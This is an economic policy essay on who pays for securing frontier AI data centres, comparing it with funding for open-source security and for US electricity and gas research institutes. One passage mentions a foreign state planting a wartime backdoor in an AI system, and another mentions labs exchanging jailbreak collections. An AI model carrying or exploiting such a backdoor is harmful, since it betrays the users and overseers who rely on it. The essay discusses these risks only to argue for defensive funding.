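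IAPS cites figures showing that US data centre operators spent 40% more on physical assets in 2024 than in 2022. There is no comparable figure for security, so the conclusion that security lags behind construction rests on expert judgement. IAPS also points out that foreign attackers often break into high-security government systems, so a higher security budget would not guarantee keeping them out.

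Published commitments are firmer evidence, though only of what companies intend. IFP found that, when it wrote its proposal, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Companies revise these policies, so their present promises may be stronger. Anthropic, at least, raised its requirements in late 2026. It decided that training its next generation of models required better security and alignment than it then had, according to an announcement quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

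Guo and Tomlinson's July 2026 draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) analyses threats and possible defences but doesn't test any company's security. It covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, power and cooling controls, supply chains and staff to separate work, so NIST has yet to deal with much of the work that takes longest. Public comments on the draft closed in September. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, raises the possibility that the resulting expectations will become part of federal procurement requirements. Companies that sell to the government would then have a financial reason to meet them.

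General data centre standards focus mostly on threats from traffic entering or leaving the building, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*. The heavy traffic between accelerators during training stays inside, where conventional inspection and separation are less useful. A company can therefore meet an existing standard and still have little protection against an intruder already inside the cluster.

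In 2024, RAND judged SL5 not yet achievable. But its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) presents an SL5 design for centres that only run finished models, and RAND believes operators could build them now with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts. Devices called data diodes let information flow in only one direction, and engineers formally verify the rules by which the parts communicate.

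A data centre built to resist state attackers would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It would suit few AI companies because their researchers constantly train new models and change the software. Much of the remaining research is therefore about making this level of security (SL5) practical for a working lab. RAND's claim that the technology is ready is an expert judgement, which prototypes could test.

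A small group of specialists produces much of the public evidence, so these assessments are not fully independent. IFP's proposal comes from the team that defined SL5 at RAND, and Brass Gershovich co-wrote both the IAPS study and RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights. These specialists may well be right that companies are far behind, but their reports should not count as separate confirmations.

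### Testing the case for government money

IFP proposes a national security sprint of two to three years, coordinated by the White House. Government agencies would pay for or carry out research on hardware and software, develop better ways to screen staff, and attack AI companies' systems every quarter to find weaknesses. If the pilot centres succeeded, the government would then build and own full-scale SL5 data centres with private partners, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. IFP argues that companies won't do enough by themselves because a breach harms many people besides the company, and because a company that invests heavily in security falls behind competitors that don't.

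As an example of an external cost, IFP describes a foreign state planting a backdoor in an AI system for use in wartime. The backdoor does not hurt the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little financial reason to look for it. It has more reason to prevent the theft of its model weights, because a thief could use them to compete with it. IFP accepts that companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property, and these incentives may be growing. Thiergart and colleagues expect labs to earn an increasing share of a model's value by using it for their own research rather than by selling access. If they are right, a thief who stole the weights would take the lab's main advantage, and the lab should be willing to pay much more to prevent the theft.

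This weakens the argument that companies will neglect security, but outsiders would still bear some of the harm from a theft. A model that can do AI research would also be more valuable to a hostile state, so the potential harm to outsiders would grow along with the harm to the company. And a company's interest in protecting its own weights mainly motivates it to pay for its own defences, so it does little to prevent free riding on shared research.

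IFP's argument about competition involves both money and time. Strong security slows researchers down if they have to wait for code reviews, work on an isolated network and find a second person before they can enter a room. A lab that accepts these delays alone may well fall behind its competitors. But research into better security methods doesn't slow a lab down until the lab installs the results, and IFP argues that developing the tools would not slow AI progress. Competition is therefore a better explanation of why labs would hesitate to adopt SL5 than of why they would not fund the research. Competition matters more for chip makers, because engineers who work on memory protection are not available to make the next chip faster.

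Anthropic's recent delay is a partial test of the argument about time. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay, of at least six weeks from November to January, is meant to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), the company was not reacting to an incident. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to other work, including alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

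Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay, given that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's share price rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, which suggests that investors didn't expect competitors to take advantage of the delay. This is weak evidence, because the company had been on the stock market for only eleven days and a single price movement can have many causes. Any harm to Anthropic from the delay will become clear only when customers can compare the delayed model with its competitors.

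Amodei still believes that competition causes problems. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. In November he called for rules that would block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless safety and security improved to match. A company that lost nothing by acting alone would have less need for such rules, though it would also benefit if the rules slowed its rivals.

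Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a leading lab will sometimes give up time for security, so competition does not always stop a company from acting first. But the delay is meant to protect Anthropic's own next model. Six weeks may be enough to tighten controls on who can reach the weights, though it is far too short to develop an accelerator or a shielded building. The delay is also weak evidence about whether Anthropic would pay for research that also helps OpenAI and Google.

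### What companies have paid for together

The leading labs' main joint organisation is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Its director told a US congressional hearing in June that its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). Nvidia and xAI are not members.

The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes a research fund of more than $10 million, set up in October 2023 by the Forum's four founding members (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four philanthropic donors. The donors were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Forum does not list individual contributions, so the companies' share of the total is unknown.

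The fund's first grants went to researchers developing ways to evaluate AI models' abilities and risks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The second round gave more than $5 million to 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the Forum's December 2025 *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Judging by their titles, three concern cybersecurity. One compares how people perform in cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools, one involves a benchmark and a study of how much AI helps people, and one evaluates the cybersecurity risks of AI agents that can use computers. None of the 11 titles refers to protecting weights, chips or data centres.

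If all 11 projects received the same amount, the three on cybersecurity got about $1.4 million in total. The Forum published no figures for individual grants, so the real sum could be quite different. The Meridian Institute, which first managed the fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks in AI safety and security, which could include infrastructure.

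The SL5 Task Force works directly on securing AI data centres against state attackers, and the only support AI companies are known to have given it is staff time. It had around 40 members in May 2025, and by March 2026 its technical group alone had 100. Its draft standard names 19 contributors, including OpenAI's head of security and four people from Anthropic. None is from Nvidia, although the list was unfinished and chip providers took part in the discussions. The contributors do not necessarily endorse the whole standard, so their participation does not oblige their employers to build or buy anything. The Task Force is a project within a non-profit. Neither the draft standard nor *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology's description of the project, gives a budget or names a funder.

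The sums that companies have pooled are tiny compared with both the threat and the investment they are meant to protect.

| Item | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund grants announced in December 2025 | More than $5 million |
| AI Safety Fund since October 2023, including philanthropic money | More than $10 million |
| One state operation of the kind SL5 should stop | Up to $1 billion |
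| Full-scale SL5 data centres proposed by IFP | Tens of billions of dollars |
| Annual investment planned by US data centre operators, according to IAPS | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

Even if the operators invested only $200 billion a year, the lowest figure that fits IAPS's description, they would spend $10 million every 26 minutes. This comparison leaves out other security spending, since each company has its own security staff and may do research that it keeps private, and some also support coalitions for open-source software. But the operators could easily afford a much larger joint programme. A $300 million programme like the one in the five-company example would cost $100 million a year, or 0.05% of $200 billion. Lack of money can't explain why no such programme exists, so the more likely reasons are free riding, the difficulty of reaching an agreement and doubts about whether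 the research would succeed.

### Why companies share information more readily

The Forum's members have made more progress in sharing what they know. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous abilities of advanced AI, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. This includes ways to get around a model's safeguards (jailbreaks), the methods of suspected attackers, and signs that a model could help someone develop biological weapons. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says the Forum and its members' lawyers spent about a year defining the scope and arranging legal protections. In February 2026 the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum gave no numbers, and it has an interest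 in presenting its work as successful.

Sharing information costs a company little because it has already done the work. A lab that finds a jailbreak while testing its own model can simply warn the others, whereas a new accelerator design needs years of spending before it helps anyone. Both sides can also benefit quickly, for example if another lab sends back a useful warning the following month. A lab that feels exploited can stop sharing without losing a large investment, which is harder for a partner in a three-year research programme.

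The agreement also limits free riding, because only Forum members receive the information, and they can see whether one of them takes much more than it gives. A chip maker, by contrast, would sell a more secure accelerator to members and non-members alike. Joint research also requires companies to agree on who owns the results and whose chips come first. Exchanging warnings avoids most of these arguments, although the Forum still had to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

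The information companies share is also the easiest to part with. A jailbreak reveals little about how a lab trains its models, but a detailed account of a weakness in its data centre could help an attacker or embarrass the company. According to IAPS, OpenAI decided not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it believed the attacker had acted alone and had no connection to a foreign government. Most AI companies have no legal duty to report such incidents. More than a year after its members signed their agreement, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) was still calling for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage companies to share.

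## Open-source software, from OpenSSL to the coalitions of 2026

AI labs have pooled little money to secure data centres, but technology companies have jointly funded security for open-source software since 2014. The incentives are similar. Anyone can download an open-source library, so a company that contributes nothing gets the same fixes as one that pays for them.

### Heartbleed and the money that followed

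OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts the traffic between websites and their visitors. In early 2014, about two-thirds of active websites ran on server programs that usually relied on it. The project received about $2,000 a year in donations, according to Steve Marquess, who ran its foundation. The foundation also earned up to $1 million a year from contracts, mostly for features and support that particular customers wanted. Only one person worked on OpenSSL full time, and he had little time to review the rest of the code.

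In April 2014 researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that had been in OpenSSL for two years. A computer could test whether a connection was still open by sending a short message, which the other side had to send back. The message included its own length, and OpenSSL didn't check that the length was correct. An attacker could send one word, claim it was 64,000 characters long, and get back the word followed by whatever came next in the server's memory, which sometimes included passwords or encryption keys.

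Less than three weeks later the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years, or $3.9 million in total. Their combined $1.3 million a year was 650 times OpenSSL's yearly donations, though $100,000 was trivial for any of them. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and supported other neglected projects. By committing to three years at the start, the companies avoided some of the risk of staged contributions.

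The initiative outlasted the original pledges, but in 2020 the Linux Foundation merged it into the new Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). In *Why the security monopoly model doesn't work for AI*, sarahbmyers describes the initiative as a stopgap that depended on technology firms' generosity, and argues that money arrived in crises but was never enough for such complex code.

The next crisis came in December 2021 with Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j that let attackers take over a server by getting it to record a particular line of text. In May 2022, after meetings with White House officials, OpenSSF and the Linux Foundation published a two-year plan costing about $150 million. The plan covered research and development as well as repairs, such as replacing code written in languages that allow memory errors like Heartbleed. Six companies pledged $30 million, a fifth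 of the cost. There appears to be no public record of the other $120 million arriving.

A smaller project, Alpha-Omega, has lasted. Google and Microsoft started it in February 2022 with $5 million to help the maintainers, often volunteers, who look after the code of the most important open-source projects, and to search thousands of other projects for flaws with automated tools. In 2026 the Linux Foundation announced another $12.5 million in grants for open-source security from donors including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. That is slightly more than the roughly $10 million in the labs' AI Safety Fund, and it goes to software that the labs' own products depend on.

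Germany has used public money instead. In 2022 the government set up the Sovereign Tech Fund, now part of the Sovereign Tech Agency, which by late 2024 had put more than €23 million into about 60 projects, or a little under €400,000 each. It signs contracts for specified maintenance work rather than making donations, so the German government is a customer. It is not a committed public buyer, because it chooses the developers first instead of promising to buy from whoever meets a specification. The agency can support software that no company's customers are asking for, as long as the federal budget provides the money. But German taxpayers pay the whole cost and get only a small part of the benefit, so other governments can free-ride on Germany as companies do on each other.

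### Too many valid reports

AI tools have since changed which part of the work is scarce. Until early 2026, maintainers complained mainly about worthless AI-generated reports of security flaws. The developer of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports in January because so many were bad. The reports then improved. Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief security architect, dates the improvement to the spring, when Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model through Project Glasswing and OpenAI started similar programmes.

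Monthly reports and enquiries to OpenSSL's security inbox rose from about nine to about 70, according to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026). In May Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the Linux kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

A company that scans a library pays for the scan but not for the hours a maintainer spends on the resulting report. Security work itself therefore creates a negative externality, which grows when many companies scan the same code. The companies can't always handle the results either. Quincy Castro, security chief at Chainguard, an open-source security company, told Poireault that banks had used advanced AI models to find flaws they weren't equipped to fix.

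### Five initiatives in two months

Between late May and late July 2026, companies announced at least five large initiatives to deal with the problem.

| Initiative | Who contributes | Published contribution | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightwell (May) | IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, then paying customers | $5 billion and more than 20,000 engineers | Customers, and some universities and non-profits for free; fixes also go back to the original projects |
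| Athena (June) | Chainguard and coalition members | No sum published | Members first, then everyone |
| Akrites (June) | Over 20 founding members | 1 to 10 engineers each, plus a fee | Everyone |
| OSERA (June) | Mainly banks | $15,000 to $90,000 a year for ordinary members | Members get tested packages; anyone can build their own from the public code |
| Open Secure AI Alliance (July) | Nvidia and nearly 40 technology companies | Tools, models and research; no sum published | Everyone |

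Lightwell is a commercial product. Many companies run old versions of open-source libraries because upgrading might break their own programs. Lightwell's engineers and AI tools backport fixes, meaning they rewrite them to work in those old versions. At the July launch, the catalogue had more than 6,500 repaired packages, and customers of a premium service could report a flaw in confidence and ask for a fix. IBM first limited this service to financial companies (IBM, 2026). By October, Lightwell had fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries, and IBM had opened a version of the service to business customers in general.

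The $5 billion is far more than anyone else has offered, but it is hard to interpret. IBM doesn't appear to have published a period for spending it. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, it would pay for 20,000 engineers for one year, so many of the 20,000 probably also do other work. IBM also expects customers to repay the investment, although it offers Lightwell for free to more than 185 research universities and 100 non-governmental organisations and think tanks.

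The Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance (OSERA) is the clearest about its prices. It belongs to FINOS, the Linux Foundation's branch for financial services. Five banks (Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Royal Bank of Canada and TD) took part in a pilot that repaired old versions of four Java frameworks. The Linux Foundation's *FINOS Announces Intent to Form OSERA* (2026) describes the funding principle as "pay for what you depend on". OSERA hires suppliers to maintain each repaired version for 12 or 24 months. In October, FINOS's *Major Banks Back OSERA to Deliver Industry Wide Remediation Standards and Fixes* (2026) announced wider support from banks.

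The Linux Foundation's membership agreement bases ordinary members' annual fee on their number of employees. They receive the same releases as premier members, who also help decide what to repair first. OSERA publishes the repaired code, so a bank could build the packages itself without joining. But it would have to do its own testing and collect its own evidence for regulators, which may well cost more than $90,000. Selling members something extra on top of a free public good is a practical way to limit free riding. It works especially well for banks because EU rules such as the Digital Operational Resilience Act require them to document how they manage these risks.

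Athena instead gives its members a head start. They pool the flaws they found with AI, and Chainguard writes the patches and gives members repaired copies of the software before the flaws become public. Later the fixes go to the original projects, where everyone can use them. Until then, members that run large networks also block attacks, which protects some outsiders. Founding members include JPMorganChase, BNY, Cisco and Cloudflare, according to Poireault's *Chainguard, BNY Team Up to Secure Open Source from AI Threats* (2026). The head start creates a security risk, because anyone who compares a repaired copy with the original may be able to work out the flaw, and every additional member makes a leak more likely.

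Akrites comes closest to paying for a pure public good. Its members fund a shared response team that combines duplicate reports, helps maintainers write patches and sends the repairs to the original projects. If an important package has no maintainer, Akrites will maintain it. Katz and Baran, in *Introducing OSERA*, describe Akrites and OSERA as complementary: Akrites repairs the original code for everyone, and OSERA handles financial companies' additional needs.

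Akrites' fee amounts are not public, but its staffing rule gives a rough idea of its size. Each member contributes one to ten engineers, according to Poireault's *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (2026), so twenty members would provide 20 to 200 engineers, worth $5 million to $50 million a year at $250,000 each. Even the lower figure is almost four times what the Core Infrastructure Initiative's founders pledged per year. The system had received thousands of reports before it opened, and Robinson, who is also Akrites' technology chief, estimated that 30% were duplicates.

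Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signed Akrites' founding letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*. Meta and xAI did not, although both can use every repair that results. The others went ahead without them, as the economic theory predicts when enough companies gain more than they pay.

The Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched, divided the industry differently. Microsoft and SpaceX, which owns xAI, joined, but Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were absent at the start (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*). None of the three had given a reason, but commercial interests may have played a part. The alliance promotes AI models that anyone can download and run, while the three companies earn most of their AI revenue from models they keep closed. Nvidia sells chips to both kinds of company.

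The Open Secure AI Alliance develops tools to protect AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks on a computer. Its *AI security has to be built in the open* lists hardware identity, isolation and protected keys among the foundations of a secure system. That brings the alliance closer than the other four to the chip research that AI data centres need, but it asks members for tools, models and research, and does not appear to have a budget for developing new hardware.

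### Flaws reported and flaws fixed

Project Glasswing shows that repairs have fallen far behind the discovery of flaws. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in credits for using its model and gave $4 million in cash to open-source organisations. Participants can use the credits to find flaws and write patches, but a maintainer still has to check each patch. The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. That means about 4% were marked as fixed.

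The real share may be higher, because some maintainers may have fixed flaws without the list recording it, and others may have received their reports only recently. But Athena's figures also suggest that patches lag far behind findings. When it launched in June, it had processed more than 20,000 findings and released just over 2,000 patches. Chainguard (2026) reports that by early July it had processed more than 40,000 vulnerabilities, double the earlier number, and that 42% of those submitted were of critical or high severity. One patch can fix several findings, and some findings are probably duplicates, so the gap is smaller than ten to one, but it is still large.

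AI can write a patch in minutes, but someone then has to make sure it doesn't break the many programs that use the library, publish a new version and persuade users to install it. Users need to install it quickly, because once the patch is public, attackers can use AI to work out the flaw from it. Akrites therefore intends to judge its success by how many systems have installed the patches.

The US government's response, a programme called Gold Eagle, began in July 2026. It will create a clearinghouse that receives reports of flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure and coordinates repairs. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Treasury, the Department of Defense and private companies are expected to take part. According to Poireault, the White House said the programme would use the government's existing authorities and resources, which suggests that it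 came with little or no new money. A clearinghouse can spare maintainers from reading duplicate reports and tell them which flaws are most urgent, but it doesn't pay anyone to fix them or promise developers that the government will buy safer software.

### Crises and customers

Companies have funded open-source security after crises, but it is less clear that the money then fades. They paid after Heartbleed, again after Log4Shell, and again once AI models could find serious flaws in minutes. The Core Infrastructure Initiative disappeared, but OpenSSF took over its work, and each wave of funding has been larger than the one before. Nobody appears to have published yearly totals of corporate spending on open-source security, so it is hard to tell how far it fell between crises. The initiatives of 2026 are too new to show whether funding lasts, and OSERA's first renewals, due in 2027, will be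 a better test.

The other explanation is that sponsors pay for what their own customers need. Before Heartbleed, OpenSSL's customers were already buying features and support but not a thorough review of the code. In 2026, OSERA's featured packages included Spring Boot 2.7 and Log4j 1.2, old versions that banks still run but the original developers no longer maintain for free. Lightwell's premium service started with finance, and IBM's partnership with the consulting firm Deloitte prioritizes highly regulated industries, according to SC Media's *Deloitte joins IBM and Red Hat’s initiative to secure open-source software* (2026).

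Akrites fits this explanation less well, because it promises to repair software for everyone, including packages nobody maintains. But its founders are among the largest users of open-source software, and they sell products built on it. The founding letter covers "critical" software, and the members will presumably help decide what counts as critical.

Customer demand explains more of what happened in 2026 than the crisis alone does. The crisis prompted companies to act, but it threatened all open-source software, and most of the visible money went to business software with paying users. If this explanation is right, the funding should last as long as customers keep renewing. Old Java libraries would benefit, but software such as Slurm, which schedules jobs in AI data centres and matters much less to a bank, would benefit less. AI labs would have to pay for security work on such software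 themselves or ask Akrites to make it a priority.

It also suggests that governments can create customers without buying anything. Banks pay for OSERA's packages partly because regulators want proof that the banks have dealt with known flaws. OSERA's *Guiding Principles* ask the rest of the industry to insist on fixes that buyers can verify and move between suppliers. Requiring similar proof from AI labs could give them a reason to pay for tested versions of shared software. But regulators can only demand repairs that someone knows how to make, so this approach works less well for protections that still need years of research.

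### Whether AI makes the research cheap enough

Most of this money pays for repairs, which will be needed as long as programmers keep changing the code. Formal proof can instead rule out a whole class of flaws in advance. Until recently it was far too expensive for ordinary libraries. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years of expert work.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude, in a project with a partner called Theorem, had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude first had to fix bugs in some of the libraries, because a proof can't succeed while the code violates the property being proved. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, the proofs for one library for RISC-V chips show that single-threaded test programs built from it can't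 crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

This is a narrower result than the seL4 proof, which showed that the code does exactly what its specification requires. A library can be free of memory errors and still accept the wrong password. The RISC-V proofs also don't cover larger inputs or several parts of a program running at once. But a proof of this kind would probably have exposed Heartbleed, in which OpenSSL read memory beyond the end of a message. The limit on input size would hardly have mattered, because the attacker's message could be tiny as long as its stated length was large.

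If research becomes cheap enough, a company can gain by funding it alone. In the earlier example of five AI companies, a programme cost $300 million and was worth $80 million to each company, so none would pay for it alone. If AI reduced the cost to $60 million, any one of them would gain $20 million by paying for all of it. Each might still wait for a rival to pay, but they would no longer need an agreement. Anthropic's proofs may be an example. Anthropic did the work with one partner and without an industry fund, and the published results advertise a product it sells.

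The savings are greatest where a computer can check the answer, such as a proof. But a proof protects only those who install the version it covers, so a bank running a five-year-old library gains nothing until someone proves or repairs that version. AI does much less to reduce some costs of hardware research. Claude might verify the design of an accelerator that shuts out a compromised host, but a chip maker would still have to spend tens of millions of dollars on masks before anyone could attack a real chip.

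## Electricity, gas and oil: research paid for through customer bills and joint projects

In the 1970s, US electricity and gas companies set up two institutes that came to spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on research for their whole industries. Customers paid for most of it through their bills, at prices that regulators approved. Both institutes lost much of this funding once customers could choose their supplier. Oil companies cannot fund research through regulated prices, and have instead run smaller security projects with the US government.

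### The Electric Power Research Institute

On 9 November 1965 a power failure spread from Ontario across the north-eastern United States and left 30 million people without electricity, some for 13 hours. The blackout drew attention to how much depended on the grid, and in 1971 Congress considered a new federal agency for energy research, according to EPRI Journal's *An Enduring Mission* (2022). A tax on electricity bills would have paid for the agency. The utilities offered to run the research themselves through a non-profit organisation, and Congress accepted, according to the National Academies' *Prioritization and Decision Making In Technology Development*. The utilities founded the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) in April 1972.

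The threatened tax meant that utilities would probably have to pay for research either way, so they preferred research they controlled. Regulation explains why a single utility would still pay its dues after Congress dropped the plan. Each utility had a monopoly in its own area, and a state commission set its prices to cover approved costs. Commissions let utilities recover research spending from their customers, according to GAO's *Electric Utility Restructuring* (1998), testimony from the US government's audit office. Paying dues therefore cost shareholders little, and a utility in Ohio lost nothing if the research also helped one in Texas.

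EPRI calculated each utility's dues with a fixed formula based on customers, generation and revenue, and gave members access to all its results. By the end of 1981 it had 650 sponsors with about 70% of US generating capacity, and it expected $270 million in support for 1982 (EPRI, 1981). Its members' share of capacity later peaked at about 90%. Some utilities always stayed out, but too few to endanger the programme.

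Secure funding did not ensure that the results were widely used. According to the National Academies, in some areas during the 1980s only about 10% of results came into wide use within three to five years. EPRI's board and technical committees chose the projects, and a utility that had paid for all the research in advance had no particular reason to adopt any of the results.

### What competition did to EPRI

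Congress opened the wholesale electricity market to more competition in 1992. In April 1996 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity transmission and gas pipelines, ordered utilities to let competitors use their power lines. Between 1994 and 1996, members' contributions to EPRI fell from $424 million to $300 million, adjusted for inflation. Of the 80 companies that GAO contacted, 12 left EPRI in those two years, and most of the others paid less.

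Few households could yet choose their electricity supplier, and even in March 1998 retail competition was only beginning in the states that had approved it. But utilities expected to compete, so they were cutting costs, and research was easy to cut. Their research managers told GAO that they now judged projects by how soon the work would help reduce electricity rates. The utilities moved money from research that benefited all of them to private projects with a quick return.

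Spending on basic research fell the most. Private gas and electricity companies cut it by two-thirds between 1995 and 1996 while spending more on development projects, according to *Research Support for the Power Industry* in Issues in Science and Technology. Federal funding for electricity research also fell in the mid-1990s, but mainly because Congress wanted to reduce the overall budget. The managers blamed competition for the utilities' own cuts, and the timing supports that explanation.

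EPRI responded by letting members choose what to fund. Under this "cafeteria" system, the board approved a list of projects, and each went ahead only if enough companies bought shares in it. Only companies that paid for a project got its results. EPRI also guaranteed the results at an agreed price and by an agreed date. Only about 10% of members still supported most of the programme.

Withholding results from companies that don't pay is an effective way to stop free riding, and members are more likely to use results from projects they chose. But some companies then go without knowledge that would cost almost nothing to share. For security research this can be dangerous, because attackers may be able to disrupt a shared grid through one unprotected utility.

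The system also discouraged long or risky projects, because EPRI could guarantee a price and a date for a better inspection tool but hardly for a new way to store electricity. EPRI's managers recognised this problem and reserved about 12% of the budget for strategic research, half of which went to a unit for long-term and speculative work. At 1996 contribution levels, that unit would have received about $18 million a year.

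EPRI has survived and found members abroad, and as of 2022 it worked with 450 energy companies in 45 countries. It also spent $37.8 million of federal awards in 2025, according to ProcurementExpress' *Audit 401815* (2026). Some members commit for several years, which reduces the risk that partners leave halfway through a project. For example, East Kentucky Power Cooperative agreed to a term from 2023 through 2025 with a minimum payment of $250,000 for non-nuclear research, according to an EPRI portfolio in the state regulator's files.

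### Who pays for the grid's cyber security research

EPRI's cyber security programme has five parts: emerging threats, incident response, transmission and distribution networks, small power sources such as rooftop solar panels, and data analysis (*Cyber Security for Energy Delivery and Customer Solutions (ED&CS)*, 2024). Utilities can buy additional projects, most of which cost between $30,000 and $150,000. EPRI's *Cyber Security for Power Delivery and Utilization (P183) Supplemental Projects* lists 15 of them. About half are training courses, exercises or assessments of one utility's defences, so they are closer to security operations than to research.

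Other projects have wider benefits. A utility can pay $35,000 a year to join a project in which specialists simulate attacks on each participant and share the lessons without naming the participants. Another project, which costs $100,000, develops ways for grid equipment to verify who is sending it commands.

The federal government pays for some of the work with the widest benefits. In October 2024 the Department of Energy awarded EPRI $3.97 million to improve the security of DNP3, a protocol that over 90% of North American power utilities use to monitor and control equipment, according to HigherGov. The award was part of a larger programme, in which the department had chosen EPRI earlier that year to lead five cyber security projects (EPRI Journal, 2024). A single utility has little reason to pay for a better version of a protocol that everyone uses, but it can easily justify $57,500 for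 an exercise that tests its own staff. However, utilities also support shared security research through their membership fees.

### A surcharge on every unit of gas

The gas industry founded the Gas Research Institute (GRI) in 1976, during gas shortages. GRI planned research and hired laboratories and universities to do it, while FERC reviewed its programme and approved the funding in advance. From 1978 to 1992, the pipeline companies that belonged to GRI all added the same surcharge to each unit of gas they carried to fund the institute. In 1992 the surcharge was 1.51 cents per thousand cubic feet and supported a $200 million programme, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *GRI proposes new R&D surcharge tied to market* (1992). At that rate, a household that used 70,000 cubic feet a year would have paid about $1.06.

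The surcharge stopped most free riding because customers could not refuse it and most major pipelines took part. In the earlier example of five AI companies, a similar charge would have made each company pay $60 million and gain $20 million, and the fifth could not have left the others to pay. Yet pipelines did not have to join GRI, as the D.C. Circuit noted in *Public Utilities Commission of the State of California v. FERC* (1994). They joined because customers bore the cost and the charge put no pipeline at a disadvantage.

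Competition removed both reasons. FERC set a maximum price for pipeline services, but from the late 1980s more customers could demand a discount. Suppose the maximum was 50 cents per thousand cubic feet plus a 1.5-cent surcharge, and a factory threatened to go elsewhere unless it paid 45 cents in total. The pipeline would still owe GRI its share of the research budget, so it would keep 43.5 cents. Two pipeline companies, ANR and United, resigned from GRI, and many others threatened to follow.

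To keep the rest, FERC let pipelines take any discount they gave out of the surcharge first and send GRI only what they collected. GRI expected to lose $43 million from this in 1993 and introduced another charge to make up the difference. Captive customers, who could not bargain, therefore paid more of the cost. State agencies in California and Ohio sued on behalf of residential customers and lost. The D.C. Circuit accepted that some customers might be better off paying more than losing the research.

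Large customers objected for a different reason: they paid the surcharge on all the gas they used, but much of the research was about products they didn't need. A fertiliser factory, for example, gets little from a better home furnace. After a group of industrial users sued, a court ruled in 1989 that FERC had to consider whether successful research would benefit the customers who were paying for it. GRI could point to benefits, but some groups gained more than others. The American Gas Association attributed gas heating's record 67% share of new homes mainly to new technology, and that share especially benefited gas suppliers and appliance makers.

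### How the surcharge ended

FERC's *Research, Development, and Demonstration Funding* (1997) proposed making part of the surcharge compulsory. This part would apply to all gas carried by interstate pipelines, including those outside GRI, and pipelines could not discount it. It would fund "core" research, such as work on safety and the environment, with benefits spread too widely for any part of the industry to capture. GRI had identified about $90 million of such projects for 1997. Companies could fund other research voluntarily.

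William Hogan, a professor on GRI's board, supported a compulsory charge. At a FERC conference, he argued that free riding made it unrealistic to expect voluntary funding for research with such widely spread benefits. FERC agreed that voluntary funding had already reduced GRI's programme below the level its benefits justified, but much of the evidence for this came from GRI's own cost-benefit analysis, and GRI had an obvious interest in the result.

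Commissioner Donald Santa supported consulting on the plan but doubted the case for it. He said GRI dated from an era of regulated gas prices that had ended, and he asked why gas customers should pay what he called a nonbypassable "tax" when EPRI had never had a FERC surcharge. EPRI's contributions had by then fallen by nearly 30% in two years, so its example could be used to argue for or against the surcharge.

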